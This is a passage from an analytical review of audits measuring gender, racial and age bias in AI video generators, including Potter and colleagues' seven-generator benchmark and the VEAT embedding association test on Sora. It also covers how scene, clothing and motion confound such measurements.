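Each group's score is its share minus the average share of the other groups. With four racial groups (White, Black, East or Southeast Asian, and South Asian), a share p gives a score of (4p − 1)/3. Open-Sora's score of 0.724 for White people means the classifier labeled about 79% of the faces White. The classifier has no category for Latino or Middle Eastern people, so it must place anyone who looks like a member of those groups in one of the four it has.

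Turning all the scores back into shares makes them easier to compare:

| Generator | Men, all domains | Men, without technology | Men, occupations only | White, all domains | Old, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 66% | 66% | 71% | 62% | 13% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 75% | 69% | 69% | 41% | 8% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 73% | 66% | 70% | 79% | 6% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 69% | 67% | 65% | 60% | 7% |
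| Luma | 38% | 37% | 49% | 69% | 11% |
| Pika | 38% | 34% | 54% | 71% | 16% |
| Nova Reel | 55% | 52% | 53% | 42% | 14% |

Potter and colleagues summarise the results as an overrepresentation of men, White people and the young. The four open generators did overrepresent men, but more than 60% of the people in Luma's and Pika's videos were women, as the researchers acknowledge.

Nova Reel's male majority is also doubtful. The overall score weights each domain equally, so the two technology items, with at most 16 clips, count as much as 98 admired traits with up to 784 clips. Nova Reel showed 70% men for technology and close to an even split elsewhere. Without technology, its overall share of men falls from 55% to about 52%, while the open generators still show a clear male majority.

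Luma and Pika leaned female mainly in prompts about educational positions, activities and admired traits, and were close to gender balance in occupations. Pika showed women about 80% of the time when the prompt asked for someone with an admired trait. By contrast, Sora showed mostly men as rational and confident in the much smaller test by Nadeem and colleagues.

An average over 62 occupations can be balanced even when the individual occupations are not. Luma would score zero if it showed only women in half of the jobs and only men in the other half. Results for VideoCrafter2 suggest that this kind of split is a real possibility. Huang and colleagues found that, for a typical prompt, 93% of its clips showed the more common gender, yet Potter and colleagues found only 66% men overall. The two studies used different prompts, but both results would follow if most prompts produced people of a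 single gender and about two thirds of those prompts produced men.

White people were the largest group for every generator when Potter and colleagues averaged results across domains, but not in every domain. In response to prompts about admired traits, about 41% of the people CogVideoX showed were Black and 24% were White. Vchitect showed more South Asian than White people in educational positions. Prompts for patients produced some of the highest shares of White people, up to 79% for Open-Sora and Luma.

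One column of the health results appears to contain a copying error, because VideoCrafter2 and Vchitect have identical scores, to three decimal places, for all four racial groups. Vchitect's overall score for White people fits a health score of about 0.61, not the published 0.71, so its share of White patients was probably nearer 71% than 78%. The error does not affect the overall figure of 60% in the table.

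Age produced the most lopsided result. No generator showed more than 16% old people, and only Pika showed any in technology clips. Without technology, which makes up a third of the age score, the highest share rises to about 21%. Every generator skewed young, but the size of the skew depends on the age at which "old" begins. An equal split between young and old is a demanding standard for occupations. If "old" began at 60, for example, a typical real workplace would also count as heavily skewed towards the young.

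### Choosing between two candidates

The decision prompts, by contrast, name the groups. In outline, one prompt describes a female and a male candidate, only one of whom was hired as a doctor, and the generator must show the face of the person hired. The 480 prompts cover ten occupations, three university departments and two kinds of loan. That total matches every possible pairing within gender, race and age, with two wordings and in both orders, so that neither group benefits from always coming first.

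The appendix gives the same formula for these prompts, but the published scores can't come from applying it to all four groups over one set of clips. The lowest possible score would then be −0.33, and Pika's score for Black loan applicants is −0.832. The calculation must instead compare the two candidates within each pair and then average over the pairs. If every clip showed one of the two named groups, a score of −0.832 would mean that Pika showed the Black applicant about 8% of the time.

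Low scores for Black candidates are the strongest racial result in this part of the audit. On the same assumption, Luma picked them in 9% to 20% of pairings, depending on the scenario, and Pika in 8% to 18%. Three of the open generators, VideoCrafter2, CogVideoX and Open-Sora, picked them about half the time or somewhat more. Potter and colleagues instead emphasise that the generators tended to favour East or Southeast Asian candidates. Most did, Pika most strongly, but Luma more often favoured White or South Asian candidates.

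The generators did not all favor the same gender. Pika picked the man in about 15% of pairings. Luma picked men in about 85% of the university admissions and 43% of the hirings, although it had shown mostly women in educational positions when the prompt named no gender. On average, Open-Sora and Vchitect picked men and women nearly equally often.

Younger people appeared more often than older people in every case except Nova Reel's loan prompts, where older applicants appeared slightly more often, with a score of 0.15. The paper's statement that every model consistently showed younger people leaves out this exception.

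These scores probably do not measure anything like a decision. Each prompt names two groups and asks for one person, and the result may depend on which name has more influence on the picture. Generators also handle competing details badly. In a separate part of the same benchmark, Potter and colleagues added misleading context to prompts and checked whether the clips still showed what the prompt asked for. Luma and Pika scored 78% and 72%, and the other five scored 50% or less. A strong preference such as Pika's still matters to people who use prompts of this kind, but it is weak evidence of whom a company's software would hire.

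### History and the comparison with images

Among the seven video generators, the evidence for the trade-off that Potter and colleagues see between fairness and historical accuracy comes almost entirely from Nova Reel. It had low gender and racial skews and the highest error score on the historical prompts, 0.446, while the other six scored between 0.282 and 0.319. CogVideoX showed about as few White people by default as Nova Reel, yet its error score of 0.300 was slightly lower than that of Open-Sora, which showed nearly twice as many. Luma and Pika skewed toward women without making noticeably more errors than the generators that skewed toward men. With 552 clips per generator, chance alone could account for most of the differences in error score among the six generators other than Nova Reel.

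Comparing video generators with image generators gives a better case for a trade-off. Potter and colleagues took their prompts from MMDT, a benchmark for image generators. In MMDT's own tests, image generators had historical error scores of 0.449 to 0.636. They also tended to overrepresent women, and their racial skews were less consistent. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, for example, showed South Asian people more often than others in most domains. Potter and colleagues suggest that developers had corrected image generators in response to earlier criticism, perhaps too much, and had not yet corrected video generators.

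Huang and colleagues' evenness scores differ in the same direction. The three image generators they tested averaged 0.38 for gender and 0.34 for skin tone, compared with 0.25 and 0.21 for the six video generators. Part of that gap could come from clips without a usable face.

Neither comparison shows that generating video rather than images increases the skew, because the video and image generators also differed in their training data, text encoders and developers. The gender contrast mostly concerns the open video generators, since Luma and Pika leaned female, like the image generators in MMDT. The image generators in these comparisons are also old. In the 2026 audit of unspecified people described earlier, a classifier labelled more than 95% of the people from two newer commercial image generators as White, a higher share than for any of the seven video generators.

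### Which findings recur?

The skew toward young people is the most consistent finding. It appears in *VideoPoet*, in WIRED's clips from Sora, and in all seven generators that Potter and colleagues tested, across different prompts and labelling methods.

Some pairings of job and gender also recur across audits. Nadeem and colleagues, WIRED and Kapwing all found that CEOs were mostly or entirely men. Together they covered two versions of Sora and three other products. There is less evidence that nurses and secretaries appear as women, since it comes from ten Sora clips for each job.

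The White majority recurs too, but whether it counts as overrepresentation depends on the standard. All seven generators showed White people more often than an equal share of 25%. The census figure Kapwing uses is 61.6%, the share of US residents who identify as White only. CogVideoX and Nova Reel fall well below that, at 41% and 42%, and VideoCrafter2 and Vchitect roughly match it. Only Open-Sora, Pika and Luma are clearly above it. Kapwing's total of 67.1% for its four generators is also close to the census figure.

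Generators differ in their overall balance of men and women, in the racial groups they show for particular topics, and in which of two candidates they pick. Some of this variation comes from the audits themselves. For VideoCrafter2, Potter and colleagues' portrait prompts give 62% White people, while VideoBiasEval's neutral activity prompts give about 89%. The two audits also use different labelling models and ethnic categories. The gap of about 27 points for this one generator is larger than the gap between most pairs of generators in the comparison of seven.

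## Which social and non-social associations have been tested?

When a prompt names the group, as in "an African American man", counting the people shown reveals little about bias, but the clips may still look more pleasant for one group than for another. Association tests use embeddings to measure such differences. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, a University of Washington audit, is by its own account the first to apply these tests to generated video. It tested how closely Sora's clips of flowers, weapons, ten kinds of scene and several groups of people resemble clips of pleasant things. It also tested how closely clips of 17 occupations and 7 awards resemble clips of men, women, White people and Black people.

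### From reaction times to embeddings

The method comes from the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. People sort words with two keys as fast as they can. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairing. Most people sort faster in the first round, and psychologists use the difference in speed to measure how strongly people link flowers with pleasantness. The same procedure can also measure associations with names common among White or Black Americans.

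Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, measured associations using distances between word embeddings instead of reaction times. They used GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text, which place words that appear in similar contexts close together. Using the psychologists' word lists, they found that flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, and that White names were closer to pleasant words than Black names were. They warn against comparing the sizes of these effects with those from the human test, because the human test measures variation among people and theirs measures variation among words.

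Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, then applied the same formulas to photographs, using two image encoders trained on the same 1.2 million images. In one encoder, light-skinned faces were much closer to pleasant pictures than dark-skinned faces were, with an effect size of 1.26. In the other, the effect size was −0.19, small enough to be chance. Both tests used the same faces and pleasant pictures, so the difference came from the choice of encoder.

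The closest predecessor of the video test used generated still images. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate plain pictures of a concept, then added pleasant or unpleasant words to the prompt and generated more. It used CLIP to measure which of the two altered sets the plain pictures resembled more. Pictures of European Americans resembled the pleasant versions slightly more than pictures of African Americans did, but chance could explain the difference. In a separate comparison of skin tones, pictures of dark-skinned people resembled the pleasant versions clearly more than pictures of light-skinned people did.

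### How the video test works

The Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) uses four sets of clips. Two are targets, such as flowers and insects, and two are attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant things. The researchers made 3,660 Sora clips, in 122 sets of 30. Sora had no public programming interface at the time, so they typed the prompts and downloaded the clips by hand.

Eight of the sets (pleasant and unpleasant things, flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, and White and Black names) each contain ten words from the older word lists, and each word was used three times. Prompts for the pleasant clips, such as "A video of love", used words including "caress", "heaven" and "friend". Prompts for the unpleasant clips used words such as "murder", "filth" and "grief". Prompts for people asked for a face on a grey background.

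The researchers took a frame every quarter of a second from each five-second clip, ran all 20 frames through CLIP's image encoder, and averaged the embeddings into one. Averaging discards the order of the frames.

They then compared clips by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each target clip x gets a score:

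s(x) = average cosine similarity to the pleasant clips − average cosine similarity to the unpleasant clips

A positive score means that the clip lies closer to the pleasant clips. The effect size compares the scores of the two targets:

d = (average score of target 1 − average score of target 2) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for all target clips combined. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

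Suppose there are only two flower clips and two insect clips, with these invented similarities:

| Clip | Similarity to pleasant clips | Similarity to unpleasant clips | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Iris | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Bedbug | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Flea | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.112, so d is 0.20 / 0.112, or 1.79.

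The researchers used a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce such a difference. The test sets aside the labels "flower" and "insect", divides the clips into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Four clips allow six divisions, and only the original one gives a difference this large. The probability, or p-value, is one in six, which is weak evidence despite the very large d. Two sets of 30 clips allow about 10¹⁷ divisions, so a program tries a random sample of them instead.

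With equal groups, d cannot exceed 2. If the two averages differ by Δ, each is Δ/2 from the overall average, so the variance of all the scores, σ², is the variance within the groups plus (Δ/2)². It is smallest when every clip in a group has the same score, which gives σ = Δ/2 and d = Δ / (Δ/2) = 2. In the example, the variance within the groups is 0.0025 and (Δ/2)² is 0.01, so σ² is 0.0125. Some programs divide by one less than the number of clips when they calculate σ, which lowers the maximum d for 60 clips to 1.98.

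This ceiling compresses the differences between large effects. When d rises from 1.04 to 1.41, the gap between the groups grows from about 1.2 to 2.0 within-group standard deviations.

The effect size also does not show how large the raw difference in similarity was. In the still-image results of Wang and colleagues, two tests had almost the same raw difference, 0.025 for skin tone and 0.026 for careers and family, but their effect sizes were 1.24 and 0.64, ignoring the sign, because the skin-tone scores varied less. Faces on a plain background probably vary little too, so a small difference between two groups of them can produce a large effect size.

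For an occupation, the researchers used only one target set, such as clips of nurses, and compared it with clips of men and clips of women. They call this the single-category version, or SC-VEAT. Each nurse clip gets a score as before, and the effect size is the average of these scores divided by their standard deviation.

The effect size in this version is not capped at 2. If thirty clips all scored between 0.020 and 0.022, the effect size would be above 20, even though each clip leaned only slightly towards men. The older single-category test for words instead divides by how much one word's similarities vary across all the attribute words. The scores in the Sora audit, mostly below 1, would fit that formula at least as well.

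A score of zero is also harder to interpret when there is only one category. When an auditor subtracts the score for insects from the score for flowers, anything the two sets have in common cancels out, but nothing cancels with a single set. Human annotators saw men in more than 27 of Sora's 30 doctor clips, yet the score for doctors was −0.04, which is slightly towards women. The researchers attribute this mismatch to features such as clothing.

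### Tests with a known answer

The comparisons of flowers with insects and instruments with weapons check the method. Nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant than insects, neither comparison involves a social group, and earlier researchers ran both on people, words and pictures. If the test failed on these comparisons, its results on race could not be trusted. The table also includes the comparison of White and Black Americans. An asterisk marks results with a p-value above 0.05.

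| Comparison on pleasantness | People | Words | Photographs (two encoders) | Generated images | Sora clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers over insects | 1.35 | 1.50 | 0.34* and 1.69 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Instruments over weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 | not tested | 0.53* | 1.18 |
| White over Black Americans | 1.17 | 1.41 | −0.62* and −0.57* | 0.32* | 1.13 |

Sora's clips pass both checks. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* says they replicate both the direction and the magnitude of earlier results, but the claim about magnitude is doubtful. Effect sizes aren't comparable across columns, and even the two encoders for photographs give widely different values for flowers.

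The flower result may also come from CLIP detecting colour rather than pleasantness, though the two often go together. Flowers and "heaven" may both produce bright, colourful clips, while insects and "filth" produce dark, brown ones. Steed and Caliskan tried to reduce this problem by collecting several pictures for each word and preferring objects against a plain background.

The researchers ran a second check with OASIS, a collection of photographs that people have rated for pleasantness. They chose five of its most pleasant categories and five of its least pleasant, and asked Sora for 30 clips of each. The single-category scores ranged from 0.09 (penguins) to 0.50 (rainbows) for the pleasant categories, and from −0.23 (tumours) to −0.93 (war) for the unpleasant ones. All ten scores have the expected sign, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. The scores correlate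 with the human ratings at 0.91.

That correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between the pleasant and unpleasant categories. The human ratings all lie between 6.2 and 6.4 for the pleasant categories and between 1.4 and 1.6 for the unpleasant ones. Among the five unpleasant categories alone, the correlation is 0.04. The check is therefore good evidence that the test can distinguish a beach from a garbage dump, but hardly any evidence that it can rank things of middling pleasantness, which presumably include ordinary faces on a grey background.

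### Pleasantness, race and gender

The tests on people follow the same pattern as the test on flowers. To make the effect sizes easier to compare, the last column gives the chance that a random clip from the first group scores higher than a random clip from the second, assuming the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| First group | Second group | d | Chance that the first scores higher |
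|---|---|---|---|
| European American names | African American names | 1.04 | 81% |
| Female terms | Male terms | 0.98 | 79% |
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 | 83% |
| Women | Men | 1.07 | 81% |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 | 92% |
| European American women | European American men | 1.15 | 84% |
| African American women | European American men | 1.35 | 90% |
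| African American women | European American women | 0.24 | 57% |

The same calculation gives 96% for flowers over insects. The names included Emily and Jamel, and the terms included "sister" and "boy". All but the last comparison are large by the usual convention.

In these clips, European Americans were closer to pleasantness overall, but the gap appeared only among men. White men scored far above Black men, while Black women scored slightly above White women, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.351).

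The overall d of 1.13 must come from other clips or another calculation, because pooling these four sets could not produce it. Given the other results, combining the men and women of each race would give a d of at most about 0.9, or about 0.5 if the scores varied equally in every set. Perhaps separate prompts named a race without a gender. If Sora generated mostly men for those prompts, the comparison would largely repeat the one between White and Black men.

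Half of the names on each list in the names test are women's, so a d of 1.04 would be hard to reach if the gap existed only among men. Sora may treat a name such as Lashandra differently from the words "African American woman", but the published scores do not separate male and female names.

The larger effects are unlikely to be due to chance, although the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate. The permutation test treats 30 clips as 30 independent observations, but the clips for names come from only ten names, and those for male and female terms from only five words each. If Sora happened to make every clip of "Percell" gloomy, three of the 30 clips would be gloomy for the same reason.

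The clips of pleasant and unpleasant things create a larger uncertainty. Some of the words, such as "caress", "friend", "murder" and "abuse", are hard to depict without people. If Sora put women in its clips of a caress and men in its clips of a murder, all women would score closer to pleasantness because women appear in the pleasant clips. That would still be a stereotype in Sora, but a different one from making women's faces look more pleasant. Steed and Caliskan guarded against this in their photographs: when an attribute involved groups of people, they chose only pictures in which the groups under comparison appeared equally. The Sora researchers describe no such balancing, but someone could check for the problem by counting who appears in their 60 attribute clips.

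### Occupations and awards

For occupations and awards, the researchers used the single-category version, with clips of men and women, or of European Americans and African Americans, as the attributes. They chose jobs that earlier work had linked to a gender or a race. Clips for the five jobs they class as White, such as lawyer and scientist, were associated more strongly with European Americans than with African Americans, with an average d of 0.93. Clips for the five jobs they class as Black, such as bus driver and janitor, were also associated more strongly with European Americans, but with an average d of only 0.27.

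That second result could reflect the workforce rather than an erasure of Black workers. According to the US labour statistics in the paper, all five "Black" jobs are majority White. Even among security guards, 55.2% are White and 27.5% are Black. The classes are also loosely defined, since secretaries are 19.3% Black but are not in the Black class, while janitors (17.9%) and cashiers (14.2%) are.

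Across the jobs tested, the gender scores correlated at 0.93 with the share of men in the workforce, and the race scores at 0.83 with the share of White workers. With only 17 jobs, the usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.81 to 0.97 for gender and from about 0.58 to 0.94 for race. The gender correlation is strong even at the low end of its interval. But the jobs range from 4% men among secretaries to 95% among airline pilots, and such extremes tend to produce higher correlations than a random selection of jobs would.

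The two measures in the race correlation also don't quite match. The scores compare White people with Black people, while the workforce figure is the share of all workers who are White. Housekeepers are 76.3% White and 15.2% Black, and software developers are 69.3% White and 4.8% Black. Housekeeping therefore has the higher share of White workers, but software development has about 14 White workers for every Black worker, compared with about 5 in housekeeping.

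For the awards, the researchers correlated the scores with the make-up of past laureates:

| Award | Laureates | Women | Black laureates | Share not Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Peace Prize | 111 | 19 | 12 | 89.2% |
| Nobel Literature Prize | 121 | 18 | 4 | 96.7% |
| Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences | 96 | 3 | 1 | 99.0% |
| Nobel Chemistry Prize | 195 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Nobel Physics Prize | 226 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
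| Nobel Medicine Prize | 229 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| Turing Award | 79 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

The correlation for race is 0.99, the highest in the paper and the least informative. Five of the seven awards have no Black laureate or only one, so their shares are too similar to show whether the scores follow them. The correlation therefore depends on the Peace and Literature prizes, and mostly on Peace, which alone accounts for more than three quarters of the variation in the shares. It would be 0.95 even if the Peace Prize had a lower score and the other six awards all had the same score, so it shows little more than that Sora's Peace laureates are less White than its other laureates.

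The gender correlation of 0.88 has a milder form of the same weakness. Men make up 83% to 85% of the Peace and Literature laureates and 94% to 98% of the others, so the awards form two clusters. With seven awards, the confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.98. Although men won 83% of the Peace Prizes awarded to individuals, the Peace Prize clips leaned slightly towards women, at −0.10.

Counting would have been simpler than the embedding test for both occupations and awards. An auditor can label the people in 30 clips of engineers and count the men without using an encoder, and a result of zero is easy to interpret. The embedding test is more useful for pleasantness, which an auditor can't count.

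### How much of the effect comes from CLIP?

All of these scores depend on CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images and may have learned the same associations that the test is meant to detect in Sora. If CLIP itself places Black men's faces closer to unpleasant things, videos from an unbiased generator would still produce a positive d.

There is good evidence that CLIP has such associations. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models, using existing images and text and no generator. Of the 3,406 results, 79% matched the direction of human associations. In the tests that used only images, as the Sora audit does, the average association ran in the same direction as Sora's on every shared comparison: flowers over insects, instruments over weapons,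 women over men and White over Black Americans. The average d was above 1 for the flower and instrument comparisons.

The Sora researchers cite these CLIP results among the earlier findings their test replicates, and they count the agreement as validation. But we would also expect agreement if CLIP were producing the effect. The flower test has the same problem, because it confirms that CLIP and Sora together link flowers with pleasantness, and CLIP already does so without Sora.

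The size of the effect probably depends on which CLIP model the auditor picks. Ghate and colleagues found that training data mattered most, while architecture and model size made no significant difference. Models trained on OpenAI's original data had effect sizes about 0.35 higher than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose curators had replaced names with a generic "person". Models trained on DFN, a heavily filtered dataset, had effect sizes about 0.61 higher than the CC12M models. These differences are averages over all the tests, so they can't be used to correct Sora's race result, but they are large next to the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

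Still, CLIP's own bias is unlikely to fully explain these results. In CLIP, the associations with social groups are weaker than those with flowers and instruments, and they vary more from model to model. In the Sora clips, the effect sizes (d) for race (1.13) and gender (1.07) are close to that for instruments (1.18). Sora may add a bias of its own, or the uniform grey backgrounds may increase d by making the faces more alike.

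The researchers compared some of their results with human judgement by having annotators count the men and the European Americans in each set of occupation and award clips. For the sets with significant effects, the majority the annotators saw matched the direction of the embedding score. A smaller set of more detailed scenes gave similar results. CLIP is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the strong occupational effects, but the comparison provides little evidence about their size.

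The audit's pleasantness results were not checked against human judgments. Nobody asked the annotators whether the clips of White men looked more pleasant than those of Black men, so the audit's most striking results depend on CLIP alone.

The formula has also drawn criticism in its original use on words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the word test systematically overestimates bias. According to *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a measured effect may be an artefact of how the embeddings are distributed. Neither work deals with video, but VEAT uses the same formula.

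Testing matched real footage would be the most direct way to tell whether the association comes from Sora or CLIP. An auditor could film White and Black men with the same framing, lighting, background and expression, embed the footage with the same CLIP model, and compare it with the same pleasant and unpleasant clips. If the real footage also produced a d of 1.4, CLIP could explain the result on its own. If d were near zero, the difference would come from how Sora portrays the two groups. For results in between, the auditor should compare the raw similarity differences, since real and generated faces may vary by different amounts. Alvero and colleagues applied the same logic to attractiveness by comparing the gap among generated faces with the gap among photographs.

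The non-social check would be easier to run with OASIS, because its photographs already exist. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a single-category test on the 50 OASIS photographs with the most extreme ratings to study CLIP-type models themselves. Running the photographs of lakes and garbage dumps through the encoder used for Sora would show how much of the 0.91 correlation would remain without Sora. The photographs could also replace Sora's clips as the pleasant and unpleasant attributes, if the auditor balanced the people in them.

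A second encoder would also test whether the result depends on one model's quirks. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated all their word tests with a second set of embeddings, and the gender scores of occupations correlated at 0.88 between the two sets. With the skin-tone photographs, however, the effect disappeared when a second encoder was used. Two encoders may agree because both have learned the same stereotypes from the web, so an auditor would also want people to rate the pleasantness of the clips without knowing the purpose of the study. Sora is offline, but both steps could use the original clips if these are among the data that the Sora researchers have released.

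## How can scene, motion and background be held constant?

A generated clip of a nurse usually differs from a clip of an engineer in more than the person. The nurse may stand in a bright ward in pale scrubs, while the engineer walks across a dim workshop in a hard hat. If an embedding test places the nurse closer to pleasant things, the cause could be her face, the lighting, the clothes or the camera movement. Statisticians call such rival causes confounds. Counting people avoids much of this problem, but an association test uses the whole picture.

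Auditors of video generators have dealt with variation in scene, motion and background by removing the scene, by fixing the event in the prompt, or by letting the scene vary and asking people to check the result.

### A face on a grey background

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* minimizes the scene by requesting "A video of the face of" someone "on a gray background" in every prompt for people, whether the person is a doctor, a laureate or an African American man. The researchers adapted this wording from Bianchi and colleagues' audit of still images. They chose Sora's shortest clip length, five seconds, because they wanted to study who appears rather than longer actions or stories.

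In the occupation tests, the clips of doctors, men and women all have the same backdrop, so it adds about the same similarity to every comparison and cancels out. In the pleasantness tests, the clips of "heaven" or "murder" have no grey backdrop, but both groups of faces do. The background could still matter if Sora made the grey darker for one group. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), an audit of generated pictures of objects, lists background colour among the ten features that varied most with the demographic words in the prompt. Asking for grey should limit such variation, and an auditor could measure the rest from the pixels at the edge of the frame.

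A more serious drawback is that the scene may be part of the stereotype. Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) paid attention to backgrounds, poses, clothing and props when they judged generated pictures, and one of them associated a particular kind of background with a French person. A generator that always put one group in shabby rooms could pass a test that specifies a grey background. The Sora researchers acknowledge that real users are unlikely to make such bare clips. Their template is a good test of whether the faces differ, but it can't show whether the generator treats the groups alike in ordinary use.

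### The doctor's coat

A close-up of a face still shows a collar, and perhaps a coat or a stethoscope. This probably explains the gender score of −0.04 for doctors, whose clips almost all showed men.

The researchers had first compared Sora's doctor clips with plain clips of men and women. To test the explanation, they compared the same doctor clips with new ones generated from the prompts "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". The effect size rose above 0.8 in the direction of men.

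For example, suppose the doctors' faces make their clips 0.03 more similar to clips of men, while their clothes make the clips 0.03 more similar to clips of women. The two effects cancel, and the score is zero. If everyone in the comparison clips is also dressed as a doctor, the clothes add about the same similarity to both sides, which leaves the 0.03 from the faces.

The correction is convincing for doctors, but the researchers applied it only to doctors, engineers and software developers, whose scores looked too low for the number of men on screen, and they report the new effect size only for doctors. Clothing could just as easily have exaggerated a score that looked right, such as the one for nurses, and without the correction this would go unnoticed. The correlation of 0.93 between the gender scores and the gender makeup of the workforce still uses the uncorrected comparison.

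The correction also assumes that Sora shows male and female doctors in similar clothes. If the men wear white coats and the women wear scrubs, clothing will again affect the comparison. An auditor can check this by watching the 60 comparison clips.

The pleasantness tests have no such correction. Prompts for the face of a White or a Black man don't specify clothing, so the large gap between those two groups could partly reflect differences in clothes, such as shirts versus hooded tops. Adding "wearing a plain white T-shirt" to both prompts would be an easy way to test this.

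### What averaging does to motion

The grey-background prompt removes most movement from the clips. The measure then removes the order of whatever movement is left. Each clip's embedding v is the average of its 20 frame embeddings:

v = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₂₀) / 20

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so playing a clip backwards or shuffling its frames doesn't change v. The clip's similarity to every other clip and its association score therefore stay the same too. A video of a man helping a child to her feet would score the same as its reversal, in which he lowers her to the ground.

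Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RESUME*, tested this on real videos with two image encoders. Reversing a clip changed the score computed from averaged frames by 0.0000. It changed the answer given by a second score, which weighted the same frames by time, on 75% to 86% of the clips. The frame embeddings evidently contain information about order, and averaging discards it.

Averaging a clip's frames preserves some traces of motion. A runner's frames show bent knees and blurred arms, so their average differs from the average for someone standing still. Averaging loses direction and sequence, including who acts first and who responds. The Sora researchers justify it by the simple backgrounds and low movement of their clips, which is reasonable for those clips. But the same measure would still lose the order of events in clips with more movement.

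Audits that label frames can have the same problem. Neither the majority vote nor the stability score of Cai and colleagues depends on the order of the frames, so an auditor would need the sequence of labels to distinguish a face whose label flickers from a second person who walks in near the end.

*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) describes a useful test of whether a measure responds to order. The paper adapts an existing video embedding for searches in which timing matters, then measures the improvement over the original embedding on normal clips and on reversed ones. It splits the improvement into a part a that doesn't depend on order and a part b that changes sign under reversal:

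improvement on normal clips = a + b

improvement on reversed clips = a − b

The value of b is half the difference between the two lines. Dividing b by the first line gives the share of the improvement that comes from order. If the adapted embedding gains 10 points on normal clips and loses 6 on reversed ones, b is 8 and the share is 80%. In the paper's own tests, the share was about 77%.

A simpler test is to reverse all the clips and run the audit again. If no score changes, the audit has not measured the order of events. A similarly adapted embedding could fix the measure, but the prompts would also have to specify movement.

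### One event, different people

Cai and colleagues hold the action constant and vary the actor. Each prompt consists of an actor, a verb and a context. One reads "A person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen" and then adds details about warm light and the smell of vanilla. They chose 42 verbs that earlier research had linked to a gender or an ethnic group and that are easy to recognise in a short clip, such as "cook", "pray", "fish" and "sweep". Using "a person" as the actor gives 42 prompts, and naming each of seven ethnic groups gives another 294. At ten clips per prompt, this makes 3,360 clips per generator.

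All the wording comes from a fixed list, so two prompts for the same verb differ only in the actor. Cai and colleagues say this lets them attribute differences to the demographic words and rule out "uncontrolled contextual drift".

That claim holds for the text but not for the picture. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) used image prompts that differed only in their gender words, and found that objects not mentioned in the prompts appeared at different rates for each gender. Similarly, a prompt for "an East Asian person" may produce a different kitchen from one for "a White person". This matters less for Cai and colleagues than it would for an embedding test, because they record only gender and ethnicity. It could still affect their ethnicity labels, since the labelling models process the whole frame and may use the kitchen as a cue when the face is unclear.

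The template also ties each verb to a single context. If most of the bakers are women, the cause could be either the baking or the cosy kitchen. Separating the two would require prompts that set baking in several places, including a factory, and prompts that set several activities in the same kitchen.

Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) did something similar with still images in *ContextBias*. They prompted four generators to depict each of 92 occupations with no context, in a related place and activity, and in an unrelated place and activity. This produced 66,240 images, and a vision-language model labelled 30 features of each.

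In the highlighted examples, the gender split changed little across the three conditions. Dancers were women in 98% to 100% of images, depending on the generator, and the share changed by an average of one percentage point between conditions. Mechanics were men in 94% to 100%, with an average change of 3.8 points. Scene features and framing varied more with context. The gender skew in these occupations is among the most persistent, so results may well differ for jobs with a more even gender split.

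Some clothing also persisted. Welders wore gloves in about 30% of images, and the rate changed by less than three percentage points between conditions in every generator. If video generators behave the same way, moving a welder to a park will change the background but won't remove the clothing confound.

### Editing one clip instead of generating two

A stricter control starts from one picture and changes only the person. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this with photographs. Under its editing prompt, an image model should alter the face and leave the clothing, body shape, pose, background and camera alone, although hair and accessories may change where necessary. This can put a woman's face on a man's body, so the paper also calculates its gender results separately for matched and mismatched pictures.

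Explicit instructions don't guarantee a constant scene. *GeoBiaset* (2026) places people of seven races, in four combinations of gender and attire, on one background photograph. The editing prompt says to keep the background and lighting, but according to the paper, composition and background may still vary between the 28 versions.

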